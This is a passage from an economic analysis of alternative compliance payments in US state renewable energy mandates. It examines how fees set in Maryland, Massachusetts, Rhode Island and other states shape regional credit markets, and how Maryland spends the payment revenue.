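The table shows the average loss under several rules, relative to what a regulator that knew the costs in advance would achieve. In the right-hand column, the value of a credit falls by $15 with each additional million credits, so a shortfall does far more harm than a surplus does good.

| Rule | Every credit is worth $40 | Value falls steeply |
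|---|---|---|
| Requirement of 12 million, no fee | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Fixed price of $40, no requirement | none | $22.5 million |
| Requirement with a $40 fee | $5 million | $12.5 million |
| Requirement with a $47.50 fee | $7.8 million | $1.25 million |

The bottom two rows combine a quantity with a price, as an alternative compliance payment does. Marc Roberts and Michael Spence analysed this combination for pollution permits in *Effluent Charges and Licenses under Uncertainty* (1976). In their scheme, a firm without enough permits pays a fee for its excess pollution, and a firm with spare permits receives a smaller subsidy for each unused one. The permit price stays between the subsidy and the fee. A regulator that chooses both well does at least as well as it would with a price or a quantity alone, because each of those is a special case of the scheme. In the example, the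 best fee is the value of the last credit the state gives up in an expensive year, which is $40 if all credits are worth the same and $47.50 if their value falls steeply.

The fee has no effect in cheap years, which account for all the remaining loss under the best fee in each column. A price floor can address the loss in those years. In the steep case of this two-outcome example, the loss would disappear if the state also bought surplus credits at $32.50.

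Economists applied the same idea to carbon markets as a "safety valve," in which the government sells extra permits at a fixed price once the market reaches that price. William Pizer's *Combining Price and Quantity Controls to Mitigate Global Climate Change* (2002) simulated climate policy under uncertain costs. The best price policy had about five times the expected benefit of the best quantity policy, and even a poorly chosen safety valve did much better than a fixed quantity. Critics objected that a safety valve with a low price would amount to a small carbon tax with no real limit on emissions.

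Dallas Burtraw, Karen Palmer and Danny Kahn raised a different problem in *A Symmetric Safety Valve* (2010). A ceiling without a floor removes high prices but not low ones, so it lowers the average price investors can expect. Suppose credit prices of $10, $35 and $60 are equally likely. They average $35, which is just enough for the project in the example. A ceiling of $45 lowers the average to $30, which is too low for the project to be built. Adding a $25 floor brings the average back to $35. Customers or the state usually pay for the floor. A long-term contract at a fixed price gives a single project similar protection.

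These results favour a moderate ceiling when every MWh is worth about the same, and a high ceiling or none when missing the target would do serious damage. Renewable mandates fit the first case fairly well if their purpose is to slow climate change. Warming depends on the carbon dioxide accumulated over decades, so a one-year shortfall in one state barely changes the harm from the next ton. The fee should then be close to the value of the emissions that a MWh of renewable power avoids.

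Estimates of that value vary widely. Lazard notes that past US administrations put the harm from a ton of carbon anywhere from $5 to over $200. Its figures for gas plants imply emissions of about 0.4 tons per MWh, so replacing a MWh of gas power with renewable power avoids from $2 to over $80 of harm. At that emissions rate, a fee of $40 per MWh is equivalent to $100 per ton of carbon.

But legislators rarely adopt a renewable mandate for its carbon savings alone. Many also want a local industry, cleaner air or steady progress towards a target, and a large shortfall may do disproportionate harm to some of those goals. Near the deadline, supply is fixed, so a higher price mainly transfers money from customers to credit holders, which favours a ceiling. Over ten years, many projects have similar costs, so a fee set a few dollars too low could stop most of them. A state that cares about reaching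 the target should therefore set the fee well above its estimate of the gap. If it cares only about avoided carbon, it should accept that little gets built when the gap is larger than the value of that carbon.

### How states fix the number

States set the fee in several ways, and the highest fee is more than three times the lowest. This table gives the latest available main-tier fee in six states, along with the solar fee where there is one.

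| State | Main tier | Solar | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island | $86.19 (2025) | none listed | Regulator publishes a rate each year |
| New Hampshire | $55 base, adjusted since 2013 | $55 base, adjusted since 2013 | Statute, rising at half the rate of inflation |
| Pennsylvania | $45 | $66.40 (2024/25) | Statute for the main tier, market formula for solar |
| Massachusetts | $40 (2026) | $232 (2026) | Regulation |
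| Delaware | $25 | $150 | Statute |
| Maryland | $24.75 (2026) | $45 (2026) | Schedule to 2030 |

Suppliers and lenders can easily look up a fee set in statute years ahead, but only the legislature can correct it. Pennsylvania adopted its $45 fee in 2004. By the regional price index that the Massachusetts Department of Energy Resources uses, $45 in 2025 bought about as much as $27 did in 2004. Legislators can build in an adjustment, as New Hampshire's law does (New Hampshire General Court, *Renewable Energy Fund*). They can also remove the fee. BillTrack50's *NH HB1542* (2025) summarises a New Hampshire bill, in committee in April 2026, that would set every fee at $0 from 2027. Credits would then be worthless for compliance, because a supplier could meet its whole obligation for nothing.

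A regulator can act faster than a legislature and use more technical evidence. It can also change the fee in ways investors did not expect, and they may ask for a higher return for that risk. The rates in the Rhode Island Public Utilities Commission's *Renewable Energy Standard Alternative Compliance Payment Rate* stayed within a cent or so of the Massachusetts Class I fee from 2007 to 2020. Massachusetts then stopped indexing its fee to inflation and set it by regulation, and the Rhode Island fee is now more than twice the Massachusetts fee.

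Pennsylvania sets its solar fee at roughly twice the average credit price, so the fee has adjusted to the market without any new law, falling from $654.37 in 2009/10 to $66.40 in 2024/25. But the state can calculate the average only after suppliers have bought their credits, so suppliers do not know the exact fee when they decide whether to buy. The formula also does not protect developers when credit prices fall, because the fee falls too.

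The published fee also needs to match what the supplier actually pays. Under the Delaware Code, a supplier can recover its ACPs from customers if paying was the cheapest way to comply or if there were not enough eligible credits. A Delaware supplier therefore has little reason to pay more than $25 for a credit, whereas a Pennsylvania utility may pay well above $45. New Hampshire lets suppliers pay the fee only for credits they cannot find below that price, which they would usually do anyway to save money.

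### Why solar carve-outs carry higher fees

The main reason is cost. Lazard puts community solar and panels on commercial and industrial sites at $88 to $197 per MWh, compared with $40 to $98 for large solar farms. Wholesale revenue of $42 leaves a gap of $46 to $155 for the smaller systems. Of the main-tier fees in the table, only Rhode Island's would cover at least half of the $155. Owners of rooftop systems may need less from credits, because their power replaces electricity they would have bought at the retail price.

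Location rules limit supply further. Barbose points out that most states in effect require solar credits to come from inside their borders, so credits from neighbouring states cannot relieve a shortage. Washington, DC, with its $460 fee, is an extreme case. In a market that small, one or two owners may also hold enough credits to influence the price, which is a reason to have a ceiling even if it has to be high.

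States can tolerate a high fee on a carve-out because the carve-out covers so little electricity. A fee of $232 per MWh on 1% of sales adds at most $2.32 to each MWh sold. With a 27% requirement, a fee of only $8.59 per MWh would add the same amount. Still, Barbose finds that the highest compliance costs in the country come from solar carve-outs in states with expensive solar credits. As a carve-out grows beyond 1% of sales, it can become a large part of the bill.

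Maryland lowers its solar fee as its solar requirement rises. By 2030 the requirement reaches 14.5% of sales, and the fee falls to $22.50, only 15 cents above the main-tier fee. At that fee, the solar requirement gives solar almost no more support than the main tier does, and too little for most small systems.

### The case for a low fee and the case for a high one

The case for a low fee is strongest when credits are scarce and new plants are years away. In Massachusetts, the 27% requirement came to about 12.1 million credits in 2025. When the credit price is at the ceiling, each extra $10 on the fee could cost customers up to $121 million a year. Most of that money would go to the owners of existing plants, some of which would have run without it.

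A ceiling also limits what a seller can gain by withholding credits. Suppose suppliers need 12 million credits, one trader holds 1 million and everyone else holds 11.2 million. If the trader sells everything, there is a surplus and the price collapses at the deadline. If it holds back 300,000, the market is 100,000 short and the price rises to the fee. The trader then earns $28 million on its other 700,000 credits if the fee is $40, and $49 million if the fee is $70. A lower fee makes withholding less profitable, but some incentive remains. Banking makes withholding cheaper, because the trader can sell the withheld credits the following year.

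A developer whose income depends on an uncertain credit price has to offer investors a higher return. Wind and solar farms are especially sensitive to this because they spend most of their money before they generate anything. Lazard's average cost for a large solar farm is $69 per MWh when capital costs 7.7% and $83 when it costs 10%. With $42 of wholesale revenue, the gap that credits must fill grows from $27 to $41, which is more than a $40 fee would cover. A fee set close to the estimated gap can therefore widen the gap, because investors see that the project won't cover its costs in any year when credits trade below the ceiling.

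Long-term contracts can ease this conflict. Barbose finds generally lower compliance costs in states where utilities still own or contract for most of their generation, and attributes this to greater use of contracts that combine power and credits. But the fee still matters, because a retailer that can pay $25 per missing credit has little reason to sign a fifteen-year contract at $35.

Setting the fee too high or too low costs customers money, but a fee that is too low costs them more for each MWh they get. If the fee is higher than necessary, competition between developers still tends to bring the credit price back towards the gap, so customers overpay mainly in years of shortage. If the fee is below the gap, customers pay it every year and few new plants are built, apart from any that the state funds with the money. It therefore makes sense to set the fee clearly above the gap of the most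 expensive project needed, and then to check the most that customers could pay.

If that amount is too high, the state can lower the requirement instead of the fee. A limit of $10.80 per MWh sold allows a 43% requirement with a $25 fee, 27% with a $40 fee or about 15% with a $70 fee. With a gap of $35, the 43% requirement would bring no new plants because its $25 fee is smaller than the gap. Connecticut cut its main requirement in 2025 and removed landfill gas and some biomass from the list of eligible sources. *CT Electricity Rates Will Be Lowered for Eversource, UI Customers* (Greenwich Free Press, 2026) reports expected savings from the reforms of about $60 million a year.

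## Setting the fee beside other fees that compete for the same credits

The owner of a mid-Atlantic wind farm can sell its credits to suppliers in any state whose rules accept them, and has no reason to favour the state where the farm is located. When several states' mandates draw on the same supply of credits, each state's fee also limits how much its suppliers will bid against suppliers in other states. A fee can be high enough for credit sales to cover a new project's costs but too low for the state's suppliers to win those credits.

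### One pool of credits and three fees

Suppose three neighbouring states accept the same credits. Each requires 10 million a year, and their fees are $25, $40 and $86. Generators have produced 15 million credits, and the year is over, so nobody can produce more.

At a price below $25, suppliers in all three states want to buy credits, and together they need 30 million. Between $25 and $40, suppliers in the $25 state would rather pay their fee, but the other two states still need 20 million, so buyers bid up the price. Above $40, only suppliers in the $86 state want credits, and they need 10 million. That leaves 5 million unsold, so sellers cut their prices.

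The price therefore settles at $40. Suppliers in the $86 state buy all 10 million credits they need. Those in the $40 state buy the other 5 million and pay their fee for the rest of their obligation. Those in the $25 state buy none and pay $250 million in fees.

The same method works for any supply. The available credits go first to the requirement with the highest fee, then to the next highest, and so on. The fee in the state where the credits run out is the price for everyone.

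| Credits available | Price | Retired in the $86 state | Retired in the $40 state | Retired in the $25 state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | $86 | 8 million | none | none |
| 15 million | $40 | 10 million | 5 million | none |
| 25 million | $25 | 10 million | 10 million | 5 million |
| 32 million | near zero if credits expire | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The price moves in jumps. It is $40 with 19.9 million credits and $25 with 20.1 million, so a 1% increase in supply lowers the price by $15. Banking softens these jumps, because holders save credits for a later year when they might be worth more.

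If legislators in the $25 state raise the fee to $39 to get their suppliers to buy credits, the suppliers still buy none of the 15 million available and pay $390 million in fees instead of $250 million. At $41, they outbid the suppliers in the $40 state and get all 5 million credits those suppliers had been buying. The region retires 15 million credits at all three fees. The $41 fee also costs customers in the $86 state $10 million more, because it raises the price of their credits by a dollar.

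Over several years, a higher price brings in more projects. In the earlier single-state example, generators offer 4 million credits at a price of zero and another 200,000 for each dollar the price rises. With the same supply curve and fees of $25, $40 and $86, the price is $40 and generators offer 12 million credits, of which the $40 state gets 2 million. If the $25 state raises its fee to $45, the price rises to $45 and generators offer 13 million. The state that raised its fee now gets 3 million credits, but 2 million of them would otherwise have gone to the $40 state. Customers in the state that raised its fee pay $200 million more, and customers in the $86 state pay $50 million more, for 1 million additional credits across the region.

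A mandate has no effect on the credit market in a year when its fee is far below the regional price. If the state with the $25 fee repealed its mandate, the price and the number of credits retired would stay the same. Its customers would save $250 million, and the state would lose that revenue.

A state's place in this queue depends on what the fee actually costs its suppliers, which may differ from the published amount. Pennsylvania's utilities cannot pass the fee on to customers, so they may bid above $45 for credits, when a competitive retailer in the same state would stop.

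### Maryland's suppliers stop buying

Maryland accepts main-tier credits from anywhere in PJM, and from neighbouring grids if the power is delivered into PJM. The figures below come from the Maryland Public Service Commission's *Renewable Energy Portfolio Standard Report* (2024), which covers 2023, and the Commission's annual report on 2024.

| Year | Total requirement | Credits retired | Average price paid for Tier 1 credits | Fee payments | Total cost |
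|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30.5% | 14.3 million | $8.24 | $0.05 million | $223 million |
| 2021 | 33.3% | 15.2 million | $14.36 | $77 million | $410 million |
| 2022 | 32.6% | 16.2 million | $17.80 | $87 million | $439 million |
| 2023 | 34.4% | 7.9 million | $24.61 | $320 million | $564 million |
| 2024 | 36.2% | 7.0 million | $27.09 | $362 million | $617 million |

Payments were already substantial in 2021, which the commission attributes partly to a higher solar requirement. The main tier was still working as intended in 2022, when suppliers retired 13.8 million Tier 1 credits. They owed at most 14.5 million, since they sold 58.9 million MWh and needed credits for 24.6% of their non-exempt sales.

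In 2023 the Tier 1 requirement, excluding carve-outs, rose by 1.25 percentage points, but suppliers retired 63% fewer Tier 1 credits. They owed 13.8 million credits and retired 5.1 million. They paid the $30 fee for most of the rest, $262 million in total. In 2024 the fee dropped to $27.50, and suppliers retired 22% of the credits they owed (3.3 million of 14.9 million).

The Maryland Public Service Commission reports that credits cost more than Maryland's fee when many suppliers were looking to buy. It suggests two possible reasons, a general shortage of Tier 1 credits and the higher fees in states such as Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The two are compatible, because a shortage raises the price and the ranking of fees determines which states' suppliers go without credits.

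Regional prices support that account. According to Berkeley Lab's *State Electricity Resource Standards* (2025), the price of PJM's main-tier credits rose through 2024 to a record of almost $40. Pennsylvania's $45 fee was above that price, while Maryland's $27.50 fee was well below it. At a credit price of $38, a Maryland supplier saved $10.50 per credit by paying the fee instead.

The same arithmetic applies to credits that a supplier already owns, which may be why the fall was so steep. Suppose a supplier bought a credit for $20 under an old contract. Retiring it avoids the $27.50 fee, but selling it for $38 and paying the fee leaves the supplier $10.50 better off, whatever the credit originally cost. A supplier free to resell would therefore have stopped retiring even its cheap credits, except those that other states did not accept.

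Maryland suppliers' total costs kept rising while the number of credits they retired fell. Including fee payments, they spent about $27 per credit retired in 2022 and about $88 in 2024. Customers got less renewable electricity for their money, although the fee payments go into a state fund for clean energy projects.

The commission's table of costs by year lists $365.0 million in payments for 2024, but its table of compliance results lists $362.3 million. The lower figure is probably right, because the payments for the individual tiers add up to it and the first table's total cost of $616.9 million is correct only if payments were $362.3 million. The difference is under 1% and doesn't affect the argument.

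### The solar carve-out as a comparison

Maryland's electricity suppliers faced a high solar requirement and a binding fee in the same years, but the state accepts solar credits only from systems connected to the distribution grid that serves Maryland. Suppliers in other states had little use for those credits. Solar is a helpful comparison because the same suppliers were choosing between buying credits and paying the fee under the same law.

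| Part of the obligation | Share met with credits, 2023 | Share met with credits, 2024 | Average price paid, 2024 | Fee, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, excluding carve-outs | 37% | 22% | $27.09 | $27.50 |
| Solar | 64% | 80% | $58.56 | $60 |
| Tier 2 | 97% | 93% | $11.16 | $15 |

Solar retirements rose from 1.9 million to 2.6 million, while Tier 1 retirements fell by a third. The average price was within $1.50 of the fee in both tiers, but they differed in whether their credits could be sold for more in another state. A Maryland solar credit was worth about $58 in Maryland and at most $45 to a Pennsylvania supplier buying for its main tier. Of the 2024 solar credits from Maryland systems that counted towards any state's standard, almost all counted towards Maryland's. Only 12,307 went to Washington, DC, where the solar fee was far higher, and 649 went to Pennsylvania.

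That protection may weaken because Maryland's solar fee falls from $45 in 2026 to $35 in 2027, below Pennsylvania's main-tier fee. If regional prices returned to their 2024 level, some owners of Maryland solar panels could earn more by selling into Pennsylvania's main tier, where its rules allow. The 649 credits retired there suggest that at least some Maryland systems already qualify.

Maryland also has a much lower fee for suppliers serving industrial process load, meaning electricity that factories use in manufacturing. They pay $2 for each missing Tier 1 or solar credit. Average Tier 1 prices have been above $2 since 2011, so these suppliers have had little financial reason to buy credits. The state's other suppliers face higher fees and have reason to outbid them.

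### Where the missing credits went

Wind accounts for about two-thirds of the drop in Tier 1 credits. The Maryland Public Service Commission reports that the number of wind credits retired in the state fell by 88.4% between 2022 and 2024. Suppliers retired about 895,000 in 2024, which implies roughly 7.7 million in 2022 and a drop of 6.8 million.

Almost the whole decline fell on credits from outside Maryland, which dropped by about 71%, while the number from inside it barely changed.

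| Year | Retired from Maryland plants | Retired from plants elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 3.1 million | about 13.1 million |
| 2023 | 2.7 million | 5.2 million |
| 2024 | 3.2 million | 3.8 million |

The in-state share of the credits Maryland suppliers used rose from 19% to 45% in two years. Someone who saw only that percentage could mistake it for a boom in local renewable power.

The credits that stayed were mostly of particular kinds. Almost a third of the main-tier total in 2024 came from paper mills that burn black liquor, a by-product of making pulp. The number of these credits retired hardly fell, from about 1.13 million in 2023 to 1.08 million in 2024. Maryland legislators made black liquor ineligible in 2021 but let existing contracts continue, so the mills were selling under older agreements. They may also have had fewer other buyers. Similarly, all the 2023 and 2024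 credits from Maryland's trash incinerators that were used for a state standard in their first year were used for Maryland's.

Maryland's own wind farms had more choice. In 2024 they generated about 567,000 credits.

| Where the 2024 credits from Maryland wind farms went | Credits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 109,956 | 19% |
| Delaware | 46,673 | 8% |
| Maryland | 23,885 | 4% |
| Pennsylvania | 2,500 | under 1% |
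| Not yet retired | 383,930 | 68% |

New Jersey suppliers had retired none of the 2023 wind credits from Maryland. A year later they retired more than four times as many as Maryland's own suppliers did, as one would expect given New Jersey's higher fee. The largest group of credits was not retired at all. Their owners could keep them for later years or sell them in other states, and waiting looked sensible when credits sold for almost $40 and Maryland suppliers would not pay more than $27.50. Owners who still held their credits in mid-2025 had lost about $10 on each.

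The commission publishes destinations only for credits generated in Maryland, which were a small part of what the state's suppliers used to buy. For the millions of wind credits from Illinois, Ohio, Indiana and other states, indirect evidence points to other states' mandates as the main destination. Pennsylvania's utilities met their whole obligation with credits in the year to May 2025, so they were clearly outbidding suppliers in Maryland. Barbose finds that state mandates in the mid-Atlantic have grown faster than renewable generation there since 2000, with imports covering part of the gap. He names Virginia and Illinois as the main sources of growing demand, and expects suppliers throughout PJM to use up their banked credits.

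Many corporations voluntarily buy credits to claim that they run on renewable power. Barbose notes that they can sell credits that qualify for a state mandate and replace them with cheaper ones that do not. A high price in PJM therefore leads some companies to sell credits that are then used for compliance. When the price falls, companies have less reason to sell. Some of the credits that Maryland suppliers passed up may have been used for corporate claims, although high prices in 2023 and 2024 would have encouraged companies to sell.

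If most of the credits went to other states, Maryland's low fee mainly changed which state's suppliers retired them. It also affected how many credits there were, because if Maryland suppliers had bid for another 11.6 million in 2024, the regional price would have been higher and more projects would have gone ahead. The compliance reports don't show how large that effect was, and it would have taken years to appear.

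### A falling fee and a rising requirement

State law sends Maryland's fee and its requirement in opposite directions until 2030.

| Year | Tier 1 fee | Total requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $27.50 | 36.2% |
| 2025 | $25.00 | 38.0% |
| 2026 | $24.75 | 40.5% |
| 2027 | $24.50 | 44.0% |
| 2028 | $22.50 | 45.5% |
| 2029 | $22.50 | 52.0% |
| 2030 onwards | $22.35 | 52.5% |

Offshore wind accounts for a large part of the later increase, at 13.02% of sales from 2027. If no offshore project is generating by then and sales stay at their 2024 level, suppliers would need about 17 million regional credits in 2027 and 19 million in 2030. They retired 3.3 million in 2024. Paying the fee on all 19 million would cost about $426 million a year.

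Whether suppliers buy credits depends on the regional price, which had dropped to around $25 by the end of 2025, partly because of New Jersey's freeze. Maryland's fee for 2025 was $25, so its suppliers went from paying a fee far below the market price to paying one about equal to it.

The three-state example suggests why the fall might have stopped there. In that example, when supply passes 20 million, the price drops from $40 to $25 and stays there because suppliers in the lowest-fee state start buying again. In 2025, Maryland and Delaware both had a $25 fee. Maryland's requirement for regional credits, including the offshore share, came to about 15.6 million credits at 2024 sales, so there was a lot of potential demand just below the market price, which could have held the price up. It may also be a coincidence, since the cost of new projects and the value of credits in later years affect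 the price too.

Maryland's 2025 figures will help settle this. Suppliers had to file their reports by April 1, 2026, and the commission has until December 1 to report to legislators. If Tier 1 retirements rose well above 3.3 million, that would support the idea that Maryland's demand was propping up the price. Another year near 3 million would suggest that suppliers still found credits slightly too expensive, or that they paid the fee because it was simpler when both options cost the same. The price and the fee are so close that even a dollar of brokerage per credit could determine whether suppliers buy millions of credits or pay the fee instead.

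### Delaware's fixed fee

Barbose attributes large shortfalls in both Delaware and Maryland to fees that are low compared with others in the region. Maryland's legislators scheduled their fee to fall, while Delaware's main-tier fee stays at $25 unless the law changes, and credit prices rose above it. In 2020, $25 was well above the average of $8.24 that Maryland suppliers were paying for a Tier 1 credit. By late 2024, it was about $15 below the regional price.

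Delaware suppliers can pass the fee on to customers when it is the cheapest option, so a supplier that paid $38 for a credit would have to explain why it had not paid the fee instead. Large shortfalls two years in a row can also trigger a freeze on the state's target.

Some purchases continued anyway. Delaware suppliers retired 47,996 of the 2023 credits from Maryland wind farms and 46,673 of the 2024 credits, about twice as many as Maryland's suppliers in each year. The steady number suggests a long-term contract. A utility that recovers the full cost of such a contract from its customers gains nothing itself by selling the credits elsewhere and paying the fee, so it may keep retiring them even when that costs more.

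### Two fees inside Massachusetts

Two obligations on a single supplier can also compete for the same credits. The Massachusetts Clean Energy Standard sets a higher percentage than the renewable standard and accepts a wider range of low-carbon plants. Class I credits that suppliers retire for the renewable standard also count towards the Clean Energy Standard, so the net obligation is what remains after subtracting those credits.

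In 2023 the fee was $35 for the Clean Energy Standard and $40 for Class I. Suppliers met under 2% of their net Clean Energy Standard obligation with credits and paid the fee for the rest. That year they also banked about a million credits for later use in Class I.

The suppliers had spare credits but chose to pay the fee. Retiring a spare Class I credit for the Clean Energy Standard would have saved $35. Keeping it until the next year would have saved $40, worth about $38.10 a year earlier at 5% interest. Banking the credit and paying the lower fee left a supplier about $3 better off per credit, or roughly $3 million on a million credits. The state's limit on banking left plenty of room to do this.

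A $5 difference in fees was enough to leave the lower-fee standard with almost no credits. Sellers didn't have to send credits across a border or find another buyer. If the Massachusetts agencies wanted suppliers to meet both standards with credits, they would have to set the Clean Energy Standard's fee at or above the Class I fee, or reserve the Clean Energy Standard for plants that cannot sell into Class I. With credits trading near $40, a $35 fee mostly raises money because paying it costs suppliers less than buying credits.

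### Why Rhode Island's fee does not set New England's price

Rhode Island's fee was $86.19 in 2025, yet credits across New England traded near $40. Rhode Island suppliers have reason to outbid others for credits, but there are too few of them to use up the region's supply.

Rhode Island customers use about 7 million MWh a year, so even with a 100% requirement their suppliers would need only about 7 million credits. Massachusetts suppliers owed about 12.1 million in 2025 for Class I alone. Once Rhode Island's suppliers have what they need, sellers still have millions of credits left, and the next buyers will not pay more than about $40. No seller can get $86 from a Rhode Island supplier, because another would sell the same credit for less.

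The price could rise much above $40 only if credits became so scarce that suppliers in Massachusetts and Connecticut bought none. The remaining buyers would be in states with higher fees, such as Rhode Island and New Hampshire, where the main fee started from a base of $55. Those states are small, so the shortage would have to be extreme.

Rhode Island's customers benefit from this arrangement because the Massachusetts fee holds down the price their suppliers pay for credits. When Massachusetts regulators cut their fee from $71.57 in 2020 to $40, they also lowered the ceiling on what Rhode Island suppliers would normally pay, even though Rhode Island's own fee kept rising. But Rhode Island's customers also carry more risk, because in an extreme shortage their suppliers could pay up to $86 per credit while Massachusetts suppliers paid no more than $40.

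Rhode Island's high fee helps developers much less than it seems to. Suppose a project needs $55 per MWh from credits, which is well below Rhode Island's fee but above the Massachusetts fee. A Rhode Island supplier can buy credits on the open market for about $40, so it has little reason to sign a contract at $55 unless it expects prices to rise or a regulator tells it to. Whether the project goes ahead depends mainly on the fees in the larger states.

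All this applies only to credits that several states accept. Barbose notes that prices are lower in states with looser eligibility rules. Maine's credits used to be cheaper than those in the rest of New England because the state accepted more kinds of biomass plant. A plant that qualified only in Maine could sell its credits only to Maine's suppliers, however high the fees were elsewhere. Prices in Maine rose as the state phased in Class IA, a tier for recently built plants.

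### Placing a fee among its neighbours

A regulator can build a rough version of the three-state table for its own region. It needs the requirement and the fee in each state that accepts the same credits, an estimate of the supply of credits, and some idea of who bears the cost of the fee. It also needs the size of the banked surplus, which can postpone a shortage by a year or two. The table then shows the approximate fee level at which credits will run out and whether the planned fee is above or below it.

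A fee well above that point secures credits at the regional price, and raising it further changes little. A fee well below it brings in payments but few credits. Near that point, a dollar or two can move millions of credits from one state to another, so the result will probably vary a good deal from year to year.

Maryland's suppliers spent about $409 million on Tier 1 credits and payments in 2024. If the state had raised its fee to $45 to compete with Pennsylvania for credits, the same obligation could have cost them up to $671 million. That maximum increase of $262 million equals about $4.75 per MWh sold. In the first year, much of the extra money would have bought credits that suppliers in Pennsylvania, New Jersey or Virginia would otherwise have retired. The climate would have benefited later, from projects that went ahead because the regional price was higher.

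Limiting eligibility to local plants, as Maryland does for solar, keeps buyers in neighbouring states from bidding credits away. The state then depends on what its own developers can build, often at a higher cost.

Neighbouring states could also agree on a common fee. If all three states in the example set theirs at $40, the price would still be $40 with 15 million credits available, but no state's suppliers could outbid the others, and the shortage would be spread more evenly. With a common fee of $25, customers would save $15 on each of those 15 million credits, or $225 million, in the first year, but fewer developers would build for later years. An agreement on $40 would be harder to reach, because customers in the $25 state would have to pay more to reduce the advantage of suppliers elsewhere.

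Without such an agreement, other states can change a fee's effect at any time. New Jersey's freeze helped bring the regional price down to Maryland's 2025 fee without any decision in Maryland, and the price could rise again when the freeze ends. Maryland's fee schedule to 2030 doesn't account for either change.

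## Deciding where the money goes

Maryland's suppliers paid about $362 million for 2024 instead of buying credits. The money is meant to go into a public fund that pays for the renewable generation suppliers did not buy. Whether that works depends on what the money can buy and on how legislators let the fund's managers spend it.

### What a payment can buy back

Suppose a supplier is 20,000 credits short when credits cost $35 each and the fee is $27.50 per missing credit. It pays $550,000. If the state spends all of that on credits at $35, it gets 15,714, about 79% of the shortfall. Overheads and delay reduce that share further.

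| What the state spends | Credits it can buy | Share of the 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All $550,000, at $35 | 15,714 | 79% |
| 90% of it, at $35 | 14,143 | 71% |
| 90% of it a year later, at $38 | 13,026 | 65% |

Fee revenue usually buys fewer credits than suppliers were short, because suppliers mostly pay the fee when credits cost more than it does. Maryland's suppliers were about 11.6 million Tier 1 credits short for 2024. At the full $27.50 fee, that shortfall brings in about $319 million, which would have bought 8.4 million credits at $38, and a purchase that large would have pushed the price up.

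Buying existing credits also adds no generation that year. In a region that shares credits, the state would be using public money to outbid suppliers in Pennsylvania or New Jersey, after setting a fee that discouraged its own suppliers from outbidding them. The payments add renewable electricity only if the state spends them on plants that nobody would otherwise build.

### When a fund can do better

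A credit market pays every seller the same price, including owners of old plants that would run anyway. A grant programme can limit each new project's payment to the gap between its cost and its other income. Assuming the $42 per MWh of wholesale revenue used earlier, the results of a $27.50 payment vary widely across the EIA and Lazard cost estimates.

| Project | Gap per MWh | MWh that one payment supports |
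|---|---|---|
| Large solar farm, EIA average cost | $16 | 1.7 |
| Large solar farm, Lazard midpoint | $27 | 1.0 |
| Large solar farm, top of Lazard's range | $56 | 0.5 |
| Community or commercial solar, bottom of range | $46 | 0.6 |
| Community or commercial solar, top of range | $155 | 0.2 |

Grants usually come at the start of a project, so comparing them with the project's $35 gap requires converting that gap to an upfront amount. Suppose each megawatt generates 1,700 MWh a year. Investors who require a 7.7% return would value $35 per MWh over 25 years at about $652,000 per megawatt today. A $100 million grant fund would therefore cover about 153 megawatts, which would generate 6.5 million MWh over their lives. Suppliers would have fallen 3.6 million credits short to produce that $100 million.

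So the state eventually gets about 1.8 MWh for each missing credit, but total output is only 261,000 MWh a year. Discounted at the same 7.7%, the lifetime output equals 79% of the missing credits. A state that cares mainly about accumulated carbon dioxide can reasonably ignore much of that discount, but a state with a 2030 target cannot, because the first year's output replaces only 7% of the missing credits.

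It is harder to know which projects needed the money. Maryland's residential rebate programme gave $1,000 to each household that installed solar panels. In fiscal 2025 it made 1,221 awards, and the energy administration estimated that the systems would generate or save about 11,200 MWh a year. Over 25 years, that is about $4 per MWh, far cheaper than any credit. But $1,000 is a small part of the price of a rooftop system, and many of those households would probably have gone ahead without it. The rebates would match the 79% only if at least one in eight changed a household's decision.

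### Maryland's fund and its rules

Maryland puts the compliance payments it collects into the Strategic Energy Investment Fund, along with the state's income from selling carbon allowances in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market shared by several eastern states. Allowance sales used to be the larger source, but in fiscal 2025 they made up 40% of the fund's income and compliance payments made up 54%, according to the Maryland Energy Administration's *Strategic Energy Investment Fund* (2026). If the 54% consists of the $362 million in compliance payments for 2024, the fund took in roughly $670 million in fiscal 2025.

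The agency adds that the payments are hard to forecast because they depend on a market covering several states. That makes them a poor basis for a grant programme, which has to promise money years ahead. If the regional credit price falls to the level of the fee and Maryland's suppliers go back to buying credits, much of this income will disappear.

The law governing the fund, as amended by the Maryland General Assembly (2026), tightly restricts how the state can spend payment money but allows broad exceptions. Under the general rule, the state may use the payments only for loans and grants that support new Tier 1 sources in Maryland, and those sources must belong to or directly benefit lower-income, overburdened or underserved communities. Payments for missing solar credits go into a separate account and must support new solar on similar terms. At least 20% of them must go to a programme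 for panels on customers' premises, and up to 10% can cover administration. The state must move any solar payments it hasn't used within three fiscal years to other authorised uses.

These restrictions serve a social purpose, but they steer the money towards small systems, which are often the expensive ones in the table above. The customer programme offers eligible households $750 per kilowatt, up to $7,500. A ten-kilowatt system that gets the maximum uses up the payments for 125 missing solar credits at the 2024 fee of $60. At about 12.5 MWh a year, the panels take about ten years to earn that many credits.

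The main exception lets the state give the payment money to utilities, which refund it to households in proportion to the electricity they use. The utility must label the refund on the bill as a "legislative energy relief refund" and can't keep any of it for overheads.

### What Maryland has spent the money on

The energy administration expects its fiscal 2025 awards to support over 90 megawatts of new solar, including more than 2,000 residential projects. At 1,250 MWh per megawatt, that is about 113,000 credits a year, or 1% of suppliers' Tier 1 credit shortfall in 2024. This comparison overstates the fund's contribution because allowance income also paid for some of the awards, but it counts only one year of output from panels that will generate for decades.

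Much of the fund's spending has little to do with generation. In the same year it helped over 70,000 households with energy bills and supported more than 2,400 vehicle charging stations. Public schools got about $17.4 million, largely for efficiency, planning and solar panels. The energy administration's programmes accounted for 57% of spending and commitments, and the rest went through other state agencies.

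Maryland legislators earmarked $250 million of alternative compliance payments for fiscal 2027. The breakdown is in the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Utility RELIEF (Reducing Energy Load Inflation for Everyday Families) Act* (2026), the fiscal note on the Senate version of that year's main energy bill.

| Use of compliance payments, fiscal 2027 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions for new renewable plants and storage | $100 million | 40% |
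| Costs of EmPOWER, the utilities' energy efficiency programme | $100 million | 40% |
| Discounts for low-income customers | $38 million | 15% |
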